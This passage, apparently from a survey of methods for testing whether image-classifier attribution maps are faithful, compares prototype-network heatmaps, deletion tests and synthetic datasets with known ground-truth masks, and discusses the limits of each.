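| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Birds, cropped | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Birds, cropped | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

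Upsampling does worse than SmoothGrad×input and PRP in every row. It is only slightly better than random for ProtoTree, but for ProtoPNet on cropped birds it is much better than random and not far behind the other two. As the researchers point out, cropping probably helps because a heatmap is more likely to land on a bird that fills the frame. ProtoPNet's heatmap seems to be imprecise rather than arbitrary, at least on these photographs.

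The imprecision can change what people conclude about a model. On uncropped photographs, 51.9 per cent of the patches that upsampling picked out for ProtoTree had less than 5 per cent of their area on the bird, compared with 0.5 per cent of the patches that PRP picked out. Someone who trusted the upsampled maps would think that ProtoTree often recognizes birds by the branches behind them. An attribution method that correctly highlighted the bird would also score badly if it were tested against those maps. The evidence that PRP is faithful comes from the deletion test, because overlap with the bird measures only how plausible a map is.

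Xu-Darme and colleagues also used the test to estimate how much of the image a similarity depends on. They deleted up to 10 per cent of the pixels, in the order given by PRP, from the training images that the prototypes came from. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before 2 per cent of the pixels had been deleted. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop required deleting about 7 per cent. Both areas are far smaller than the theoretical receptive fields.

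The comparison between the two networks is less reliable because they convert distance to similarity differently. A prototype's own training image starts at a distance of zero, where ProtoPNet's formula is very steep. With ε at 0.0001 (a value chosen for illustration), a squared distance of just 0.01 cuts ProtoPNet's similarity from 9.2 to 4.6. ProtoTree computes similarity as e^(−d²), which would fall only from 1 to 0.99. The same change inside the backbone could therefore halve the similarity in ProtoPNet while barely changing it in ProtoTree. This difference can't explain the VGG19 result, since that network uses ProtoPNet's formula. It also doesn't affect the comparisons between ranking methods, because each one uses the same network throughout.

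### Changing everything except the highlighted pixels

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the opposite test. If the heatmap marks the pixels that determine a prototype's similarity to the image, changing other pixels should not affect that similarity. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of its upsampled map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using gradients to choose the changes that would lower the similarity most.

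| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

All four networks used a ResNet34 backbone. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's good result mainly to its similarity function, which projects each cell onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them.

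The fall in similarity is a better measure of whether the heatmap is wrong than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy could fall even if every heatmap were perfect, because the pixels outside one prototype's box include the evidence for all the other prototypes. The test shows that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity, but it searches for the most damaging changes, and an ordinary change of background might have much less effect.

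An earlier, well-known criticism is that noise too faint for people to notice can change which part of an image a prototype matches. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the clean photograph and the stomach in the noisy one. They then tried to move the best match of any of the five most similar prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs, and succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

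In a second experiment, the training photographs of half the species were compressed as low-quality JPEGs. The resulting networks were 80 to 82 per cent accurate when the test photographs of those species were compressed too, but only 45 to 50 per cent on the original test photographs. The networks had learned to use traces of compression that people can barely see, and the displayed prototypes did not show this.

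These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand a prediction by looking at matching patches, because the network's measure of similarity differs from a person's. They are less of a problem for using the heatmap as a reference map. In the first experiment, the similarity had moved to the stomach, and the researchers had added noise only to the patches involved, so the heatmap may have represented the network accurately. In the second, the heatmap could be right about which region the network used without showing which properties of that region mattered. Attribution methods have the same limitation, since they also score pixels rather than properties such as compression.

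For the same reason, a reference map may not need the remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, which was to train the networks on deliberately perturbed images. This training reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34, but it also lowered each network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

### Repairs that rely on another attribution method

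Given the deletion results, an obvious repair is to keep the prototype network but draw its heatmaps with PRP or SmoothGrad×input instead of upsampling. This needs no retraining, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. It may well be the right choice for showing people what the network matched, since it does this better than upsampling.

Using PRP or SmoothGrad×input to produce the ground-truth heatmap is circular, because the prototype heatmap was meant to test post-hoc attribution methods without relying on one. PRP is a form of LRP, and SmoothGrad×input is SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. If either supplied the reference, similar methods would have an advantage whether or not they were faithful. The choice of reference also determined which method looked perfect in the example f = 2·x1 + x2·x3.

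Deletion tests can't fully settle which repair to trust, because the results depend on the details of the test. Carmichael and colleagues started from a random image, restored the original pixels in the order given by each map and measured how quickly the prototype's similarity recovered, with higher scores being better. PRP scored 0.95 and upsampling 0.88 on a ResNet18 network, but PRP scored 0.34 and upsampling 0.42 on a ResNet50 network. Xu-Darme and colleagues had found PRP clearly better than upsampling with the same type of backbone as the second network, although their networks used its full depth. Choosing between the two tests would require knowing which pixels the network used, which the reference map was meant to show.

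Wolf and colleagues offer the most principled version of this repair. They remove the logarithm from ProtoPNet, so that the class score is a weighted sum of the distances, and then compute each pixel's Shapley value for each prototype's smallest distance. Because Shapley values are additive, the weighted sum of the prototypes' maps is an attribution for the class score. This also avoids explaining a whole class with a single prototype's map.

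A method called DASP approximates the Shapley values. It describes all the sets of pixels of a given size by a mean and a variance and passes these through the network in one pass, instead of switching on thousands of different sets. The calculation assumes that the values inside the network vary independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

They tested the maps by removing the highest-scoring pixels from each prototype's own training image and measuring how far the distance moved from zero. With Shapley values, their summary scores for the change were 3.72 on birds, 1.85 on dogs and 8.82 on chest X-rays. With upsampling, they were 0.0004, 0.0018 and 0.0014. These near-zero scores seem to conflict with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that upsampling was clearly better than random for ProtoPNet. This may be partly because the similarity score uses a logarithm, which can turn a tiny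 change in distance into a large change in similarity.

The two repairs also lead to different conclusions about what a prototype encodes. With Shapley values, the maps cover most of the image, including large areas of background, and Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the input. With PRP, deleting a few per cent of the pixels destroyed most of the similarity. Both findings could be correct, since losing a small patch can ruin a match that also depends on the rest of the image. But a benchmark that used the Shapley maps would favour attribution methods with diffuse maps, and one that used PRP would favour methods with concentrated maps.

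One reply to the charge of circularity is that the prototype network still gives us part of the answer. We know the similarities and their weights exactly, so we only need an attribution method for the backbone. But the backbone is nearly the whole network, and it is the part that makes attribution difficult.

The other reply is that Shapley values define importance and are not just one more method, so someone who accepts the axioms can accept exact Shapley values as the right answer without any deletion test. I think this reply works for anyone who accepts the axioms, but it makes the prototypes unnecessary, because we can compute Shapley values for an ordinary network's class score and compare the other methods with those. The same goes for PRP, since anyone who trusts LRP as a reference could apply it to the ordinary network directly.

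### Repairs that change the network

Other repairs avoid the circularity by making each similarity depend on a limited part of the image. Carmichael and colleagues did this in PixPNet by taking the grid from an earlier layer of the backbone, where the receptive fields are smaller. The table shows five versions tested on uncropped bird photographs. The last two columns give the share of original pixels that had to be put back into a random image, in each map's order, before the prototype's similarity recovered.

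| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Restored, receptive-field map | Restored, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, earlier layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG19, earlier layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

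Within the same backbone, moving to the earlier layer lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Accuracy is 7 points lower with the smallest receptive field in the table than with the largest. The most accurate version of PixPNet, at 81.8 per cent, has a listed receptive field of 100 per cent, so its map would be no use as a reference.

A small receptive field gives exact but limited ground truth. A field covering 8.3 per cent of a 224×224-pixel photograph is a square about 65 pixels wide. No pixel outside that square can affect the cell's similarity, so any attribution there is an error. Inside the square, we don't know which pixels mattered or by how much. We can therefore use measures like the share of attribution on relevant pixels, but not SIM or KL divergence, which require those amounts.

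The attribution methods would also have to explain the similarity of the best-matching cell rather than the pooled similarity or the class score. If a tester covers pixels outside the square, a different cell may become the best match and raise the pooled similarity. Occlusion and SHAP would then correctly give those pixels a score. The class score adds up contributions from ten prototypes, each with its own square, and together these squares could cover much of the picture.

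Sacha and colleagues keep the full backbone and train the network to ignore what lies outside the highlighted box. During training, each image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and an extra loss term penalizes any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. With both measures, changes outside the box lowered ProtoPNet's top similarity by 1.7 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent without them. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 76.5 per cent, but the second pass made training about 40 per cent longer.

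Much of the improvement came from the random rectangles. Without the extra loss term, they reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's similarity to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 per cent. For TesNet, they reduced the fall to 0.1 per cent and raised accuracy from 81.6 to 82.6 per cent. This repair doesn't depend on an attribution method, because the test uses gradients only to search for damaging changes and then measures their effects. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging change exists. Unlike PixPNet's squares, which are exact references, the boxes are approximate, but they come from more accurate networks.

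*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) moves the restriction to the input. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the photograph into regions, and the network processes a rectangular crop around each region separately. Each crop produces one list of numbers to compare with the prototypes, so a similarity can depend directly only on the pixels in its own crop. A change elsewhere in the photograph could still affect the similarity indirectly, by altering how the segmentation model divides the photograph.

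ProtoMask classified 73.0 per cent of the bird photographs correctly when it used the segmentation model SAM2. ProtoPNet, trained in the same set-up, reached 68.6 per cent on photographs cropped to the bird and 63.5 per cent on uncropped ones. The researchers hadn't tuned the training procedure for each network, so these figures are better for comparing the designs than for measuring how accurate each can be. ProtoMask's accuracy depended heavily on the segmentation model, falling to 60.1 per cent with SLIT.

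The crop could serve as a reference map like PixPNet's square, and it has the advantage of often following a recognizable part of the object. But Meinert and colleagues still use PRP to show which pixels within a crop mattered. They also use PRP maps in their evaluation, for example to measure how much of a prototype's relevance falls on the bird and how much on the background, so those scores depend on PRP being faithful.

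For a benchmark of attribution methods, PixPNet and ProtoMask are the safest references, because their design prevents most of the image from affecting any one similarity score. TesNet trained with random rectangles is better if accuracy matters more than a guarantee. A benchmark using any of the three can show that a method highlights the wrong region, but not whether it ranks the pixels correctly within the right one.

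## Synthetic images built so that the relevant features are known

PixPNet and ProtoMask limit which pixels can affect a similarity, but only within their own architectures. Synthetic images can provide a reference for any image classifier, because the person who makes the images decides which pixels carry information about the label.

Suppose every picture contains one of six shapes, the shape determines the label, and the backgrounds vary in the same way in every class. A network that ignored the shape would be right about 17 per cent of the time by guessing, so a network that classifies 99 per cent of new pictures correctly must be using the shape. The background carries no information about the label, so an attribution map that highlights it seems to be wrong. We can count such errors over thousands of pictures without asking anyone to judge the maps.

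Researchers write a program that generates images of objects on backgrounds, makes the label depend on chosen features, and saves a mask marking the pixels of those features. They train a network to high accuracy on these images, run the attribution methods on it, and compare the resulting maps with the masks. This avoids problems with both prototype heatmaps and deletion tests, because the maps and the reference concern the same network, researchers don't have to alter the images, and the mask is accurate to the pixel.

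However, high accuracy proves that the network uses the shape, but doesn't show whether it also uses other features or which part of the shape it uses. Most of these benchmarks rely on assumed answers to both questions, which researchers have since tested directly.

### Marking the part that differs between classes

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced an early dataset of this kind, an8Flower, in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. They rendered a ready-made 3D model of a plant from 40 angles, then cropped and rotated the results to get 1,000 pictures per class. In one version, six classes differ only in the colour of the flower. In another, each of the six colours can appear on either the flower or the stem, which makes 12 classes. A third has two classes, defined by balls on the flower or thorns on the stem. The mask covers the feature that defines the class.

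They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU) at several cut-offs. Each cut-off turns the map into a set of selected pixels, and IoU is the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask, divided by the number in either. Their own method had the highest mean IoU. It finds the internal filters most useful for predicting each class and traces their activity back to the pixels. They note that it needs an extra training step that the other methods don't.

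In the version with balls and thorns, a mask of the feature that is present can be the wrong ground truth. A network could classify every picture correctly by looking for balls and calling every other plant thorny. Its evidence for a thorny plant would then be the bare flower, not the thorns. Oramas and colleagues found something similar in handwritten digits, where some of the features they identified responded to a gap that ruled out another digit.

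Around 2022, Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made more detailed masks for pictures of artificial cells. Their ten classes are round cells that are plain, contain a bar or contain a plus sign; rectangular cells with one of three border colours; round cells with one, three or eight tails; and pictures with no cell. The mask assigns 0 to the background, 0.4 to the cell body and 0.9 to the distinguishing feature.

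They trained three networks, which were 95 to 99 per cent accurate, and tested eight attribution methods. To compare a map with the mask, they scaled the map's values to lie between −1 and 1 and sorted the pixels into five bands: strongly positive, weakly positive, neutral, weakly negative and strongly negative. A pixel on the cell counted as a hit only if it fell in exactly the right band.

Recall was generally low because most methods marked the edges of the cell and left most of its body blank. The plain gradient had the highest average recall, on AlexNet, because its maps surrounded the relevant area with a halo of high values. Deconvolution also had fairly high recall, but only because it scattered marks widely, and its precision was low.

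The low recall may be a fault of the mask. A network that recognizes a cell by its edges doesn't need to respond to the whole body, so a map that leaves the body blank could be faithful. The mask for a plain round cell is especially doubtful because it gives the border the highest value, although round cells with a bar or a plus sign have the same kind of border. A plain cell differs from these in the empty space in its middle. In pictures without a cell, the mask has nothing to mark, yet the network must still get its answer from the picture. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that there may be no unambiguous way to define the masks, and say that theirs depend on human judgement. Their benchmark therefore measures plausibility as well as faithfulness.

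### Keeping the picture and changing the question

If each picture contains one object, a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out, without explaining the network. Researchers can rule this out by varying which parts of the same picture are relevant.

Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset of such images, called BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions onto scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 pictures for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, 100,000 in all, so the object gave no clue to the scene. They trained one ResNet50 network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked both networks by removing parts of the pictures.

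| Pictures | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each classifier does no better than guessing when the image lacks the part it was trained to name, so a dog's pixels must matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, although we don't know exactly how much they matter to either. Yang and Kim therefore measured how much higher the average attribution on the object was for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

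Grad-CAM fell the most of the pixel-based methods. Only TCAV, which scores a named concept such as "dog" instead of individual pixels, did better. Guided backpropagation's maps changed little when the object's importance changed, and the outline of the dog stayed visible throughout.

Yang and Kim also tried to create finer degrees of importance by training ten more scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training pictures, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was a good clue to the scene. Each later classifier was trained with dogs in one more kind of scene, until the tenth had them in all ten and a dog was no clue at all. Removing the dog from the bamboo pictures lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six classifiers and by at most 2 points for the other four. Yang and Kim describe this as a general decrease, but it looks more like a single step, so the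 series gives good evidence for two levels of importance and little for ten.

Two further scores measure false positives, meaning high attribution on unimportant pixels. One is the share of pictures in which the scene classifier's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions would score about 50 per cent. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, although the gradient had done poorly at telling the two classifiers apart.

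For the other score, Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's output was almost the same as before. A method passed if its average attribution in the region the dog covered changed by less than 10 per cent. Most methods, though not Grad-CAM or the gradient, gave the dog much more attribution in over 80 per cent of the pictures.

I find this last result less alarming than Yang and Kim do. The network could still be using the dog even though the output is unchanged, because some of the dog's pixels could raise the score while others lower it by the same amount. Adjusting the pixels to keep the output constant could easily produce such a balance. Since Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, a method that reported both effects correctly would seem to highlight an irrelevant dog.

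In CLEVR-XAI, the relevant region of an image depends on the question asked about it. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface. Each of their 39,761 simple questions concerns one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a mask marks that object as the relevant region. To make the masks, they rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object.

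The network combines a small convolutional network that processes the picture with another that processes the question. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of attribution that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The table shows averages for correctly answered simple questions. The last column gives mass accuracy for a mask that covers every object in the scene.

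| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP and Integrated Gradients put almost no attribution on the background, but LRP puts 11 per cent on the wrong objects and Integrated Gradients puts 26 per cent on them. This attribution to the wrong objects may not be a mistake. The network has to rule them out to find the tiny cyan sphere, and it may use them to do so.

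The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues used the masks to choose each method's settings, and someone explaining an ordinary network has no masks. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and 5 per cent noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10 per cent noise, close to the settings Smilkov and colleagues had preferred by eye, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower and little better than the plain gradient's.

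Integrated Gradients depended even more on its settings. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline and reached 0.71 only with a grey one, the average colour of the training pictures. Arras and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline is crucial, but the improvement may be an artefact of the formula, which multiplies by each pixel's distance from its baseline value. With a grey baseline, that distance is close to zero on a grey surface, so the background gets almost no attribution whatever the network does. The method wouldn't have this advantage on photographs with varied backgrounds.

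For 100,000 more complex questions, it was also unclear which objects to mark, because some questions require the network to find one object, compare it with others and count the results. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question, from a narrow one containing only the objects that the question singles out to a broad one containing every object that any step of the reasoning selects. With the narrow mask, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients. With the broad mask, it was 0.91 and 0.87. The gap between these two methods shrank from 0.15 to 0.04, though the order of all the methods stayed much the same.

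Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI. Object size may partly explain the difference. BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, and attribution that spills over their edges doesn't affect its scores. CLEVR-XAI's objects are often small, and spillage lowers mass accuracy. When Arras and colleagues kept only the questions about large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the gradient. Object size doesn't explain why guided backpropagation did well on CLEVR-XAI and badly on BAM. The two datasets were tested with very different networks, and either result could be specific to its network.

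### Giving each object an amount of importance

A mask marks where the relevant features are, but not how much each one matters. To supply the amounts, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, calculated the labels with a known formula. Their AIXI-Shape pictures contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and AIXI-Color uses circles of three brightnesses. In the simplest version, the network has to predict the number

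y = 0.55·g1 + 0.27·g2 + 0.18·g3

where g1, g2 and g3 are the counts of the three kinds of object, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reference map gives every object the weight of its kind. With these amounts, testers can use measures such as KL divergence.

This formula is a good choice because it has no products like the x2·x3 that occlusion and Integrated Gradients scored differently. With "no objects" as the baseline, both methods would give the same value for each object's contribution to y.

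The other two formulas are less suitable. One replaces each g with sin(πg/2), so the first circle adds 0.39 to the output and the second adds 0.16. A fixed weight of 0.55 therefore doesn't describe what either circle contributes.

The third formula turns the task into classification by setting the label to 1 if n1 − 0.5·n2 is at least zero, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of, say, circles and squares. A picture has at most two squares, so a single circle is enough to make the label 1. The weights in the formula therefore don't measure how important the objects are in a particular picture. In any picture with a circle, a perfectly accurate network could ignore the squares, but the reference gives them half the weight of the circles.

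Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used their datasets to check whether the reference was right, rather than to rank attribution methods. They compared it with the output of a modified version of LIME that can try all combinations (up to 64) of the objects being present or covered. They measured the difference between LIME's maps and the reference maps with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving attribution, where 0 means the maps are identical and 1 is the worst result. For trained networks, the distance was between 0.07 and 0.09 on every combination of dataset and formula. When LIME used as few samples as possible, it was between 0.29 and 0.87.

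Using LIME to validate the reference raises the same worry about circularity as using PRP to draw a prototype's heatmap. The worry is smaller here because covering whole objects in every combination measures what the output depends on. But LIME appears to have used the objects themselves as its patches. If so, close agreement on location was almost guaranteed, and the check mainly tests the weights.

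### Using masks to choose between other tests

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, which form six classes, on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. The ground-truth mask consists of the shape's pixels.

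They trained four networks, including a transformer, and all were about 99 per cent accurate. From this they "reasonably assume" that the networks rely on the marked pixels. The wording is suitably cautious, but earlier benchmarks relied on the same assumption, and accuracy alone can't confirm it.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the masks mainly to find out which tests can be trusted on photographs, which have no masks. They ran ten attribution methods on the synthetic pictures and measured each map's cosine similarity to the mask, which is 1 when the two are proportional. They then checked which mask-free tests also gave high scores to the maps that were most similar to the masks.

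Average Drop, a widely used test, did worst. It keeps only the highlighted part of an image and measures how far the class score falls. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect result, because nothing is removed. ROAD, which did better, compares the effects of removing the pixels the map ranks highest and those it ranks lowest. It fills the gaps with a blend of the surrounding pixels.

A new combined score, ARCC, agreed best with the masks. It is the harmonic mean of the ROAD score, the share of the map that is inactive, and the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method produces after the first is used to mask the picture. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

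The ranking of attribution methods by ARCC score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs depends heavily on the network. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input, scored 0.54 on VGG11, the highest for that network, but 0.07 on the transformer. Integrated Gradients scored 0.44 and 0.17 on the same two networks. On the other three networks, the highest scores came from versions of Grad-CAM and related methods that Domeniconi and colleagues had refined by multiplying together the maps from several layers. But the refinement lowered ShapleyCAM's score on the transformer from 0.28 to 0.09.

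Any bias in the masks would carry over to this ranking. ARCC is credible because it agrees with the masks, and it favours small maps because one of its components gives higher scores to maps with more inactive pixels. If the networks used a wider area than the shape, a method that showed this would score lower both against the masks and on ARCC.

### What a mask leaves undecided

A network could tell a triangle from a circle by using the whole outline, but a single corner would be enough. The ground-truth mask usually covers the entire object, so the tester has to decide how to score a faithful attribution map that marks only a small part of the object.

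The common measures give very different results. The example here is a 100×100-pixel picture containing a filled 10×10-pixel square. The table shows scores for four maps, each of which spreads its attribution evenly over a different area. For rank accuracy, I assume ties are broken at random.

| Area the map marks | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the square, 36 pixels | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
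| One corner, 4 pixels | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Square plus a 2-pixel margin, 196 pixels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Whole picture | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the network uses only the outline, the first map is exactly right, but rank accuracy, IoU and cosine similarity are all higher for the map with the margin, even though almost half of that map's attribution lies outside the square. If the network uses one corner, the correct map has an IoU of 0.04. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because a network may rely on only part of an object. Their rank accuracy reduces this problem when a map has graded values, but not when it is truly sparse.

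Mass accuracy doesn't penalize sparse maps, but it can't tell them apart either. A map of the wrong corner would also score 1.00.

Attribution outside the mask isn't always an error. When shapes have random colours, a network can detect a shape only because its pixels differ from the ones next to them. It could detect an edge by subtracting the pixel just outside the object from the pixel just inside. The gradient is then 1 for the inner pixel and −1 for the outer one. If we ignore the signs, half of this correct attribution falls outside the mask. In CLEVR-XAI, objects often stand close together or partly hide each other, and Arras and colleagues expect this to discourage a network from relying on the surrounding background. They also acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, which could help a network recognize a shape.

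The same problem is worse for the empty shapes on the *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. A filled circle and an empty one can have the same outer edge, so a network has to use the pixels inside that edge to tell them apart. An empty circle contains only background. If the mask covers only the drawn line, as its definition suggests, it marks some of the pixels that distinguish the two classes as irrelevant.

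A tester could reduce these errors by ignoring attribution in a narrow band around each object and inside empty shapes, and scoring only the attribution that falls further away. Such a test would still detect a method that highlights the wrong object. It couldn't show whether a map of the outline or a map of the whole surface is correct, because that depends on what each network learned.

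## Whether a trained network uses the designed features

High accuracy shows that a network uses enough information to predict the label, but not that it uses every designed feature in the reference map. Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. A synthetic dataset alone therefore can't determine the correct attribution for a network trained on it.

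### Three perfect models with different right answers

Suppose every picture in class 1 contains a circle and a square, and every picture in class 0 contains neither. Let x1 be 1 if the circle is present and 0 otherwise, with x2 defined the same way for the square. The table shows three models that output the correct class, 0 or 1, for every picture. The attributions are for a picture with both shapes, and the baseline is an empty picture. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same scores here because the models contain no products.

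| Model | Correct attribution (circle, square) | Output for a circle alone | Output for a square alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mask that covers both shapes equally corresponds to the reference (0.5, 0.5). The correct attribution for the third model gets a SIM of 1 against this reference, and the correct attributions for the other two get 0.5. A method that divided its attribution evenly between the shapes, whatever the model computed, would get 1 for all three models.

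Testing the models on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the circle and the square never appear apart. Retraining, as in ROAR, can even give the wrong answer. If we remove the circle from every picture and retrain the first model, the new model can use the square and be just as accurate, so the circle seems not to have mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to ROAR in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They raise a similar objection to deletion tests. If a model outputs 1 when either shape is present, removing only one shape doesn't change the output, although the model uses both.

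The designer of a synthetic dataset can avoid always showing two objects together, but can't easily separate the parts of a single object, such as a square's corners and sides.

### A network that didn't need the central objects

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network to show that this can happen. Their dataset had two classes with a single picture in each. One picture had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top-left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. By design, both objects in each picture were the ground truth.

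The network classified both training pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each picture into one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge pictures correctly, but only one of the two central pictures, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the network relied on the edge objects and "completely ignored" the central ones.

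The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because the edge objects were enough for a correct answer. The test doesn't establish the second half. The network got one of the two central pictures right, which means it gave both the same label, but its scores for them could still have differed.

For example, let the network choose the second class whenever the score

e + 0.3·c + 0.5

is positive. Here e is 1 for the second picture's edge object, −1 for the first picture's and 0 if there is none, and c does the same for the central object. The full pictures score 1.8 and −0.8, and the edge pictures 1.5 and −0.5, so all four get the right label. The central pictures score 0.8 and 0.2, so both get the same label and accuracy is 50 per cent. This network would produce exactly the reported results, yet in either training picture the central object supplies 0.3 of the 1.3 that the two objects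 contribute, or 23 per cent.

A network that looked only at the top-left corner would also produce the same results. It could choose the first class if it found something there and the second class otherwise. Its evidence for the second picture would be the empty corner, which neither the central object nor the lower-right object covers. Comparing the scores and swapping the central objects between the pictures would help distinguish these possibilities.

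The experiment shows that perfect training accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses every designed feature. It gives little evidence of how often networks skip some of them, because with only one picture per class, a network can use any difference between the two pictures to tell the classes apart. In BAM and CLEVR-XAI, which have thousands of pictures with objects in varying positions, a network can't use an object's location in this way.

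### Making the other features useless

One response is to start with the feature and arrange the labels so that no network can be accurate without it. Zhou and colleagues developed this approach after finding that a dataset by Adebayo and colleagues (2020) didn't guarantee that a network would rely only on the background. In that dataset, the background behind a dog or bird always matched the label. Adebayo and colleagues found that a network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could be accurate on the background alone, the animal alone or both together.

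Their own procedure has two steps. Consider photographs of two similar birds, the common tern and Forster's tern. In the first step, each photograph keeps its label with probability r and gets the other label with probability 1 − r. A classifier that recognizes the birds perfectly will now agree with the labels a fraction r of the time. If it always answers with the opposite species, it will agree a fraction 1 − r of the time. Nothing in a photograph shows whether its label has changed, so no strategy based on the original photographs has an expected accuracy above

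p* = max(r, 1 − r)

In the second step, the researchers add a manipulation that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every photograph in the positive class. A network that uses the watermark can reach 100 per cent accuracy. If r is 0.7 and a network reaches 97 per cent, at least 27 percentage points of its accuracy come from the watermark.

A network could exceed p* by luck on a finite test set. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test photographs for each pair of species. With r at 0.5, the probability of getting at least 190 right without using the watermark is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. With r at 0.9, it is about 0.8 per cent, so a tester who trains many networks would need more photographs.

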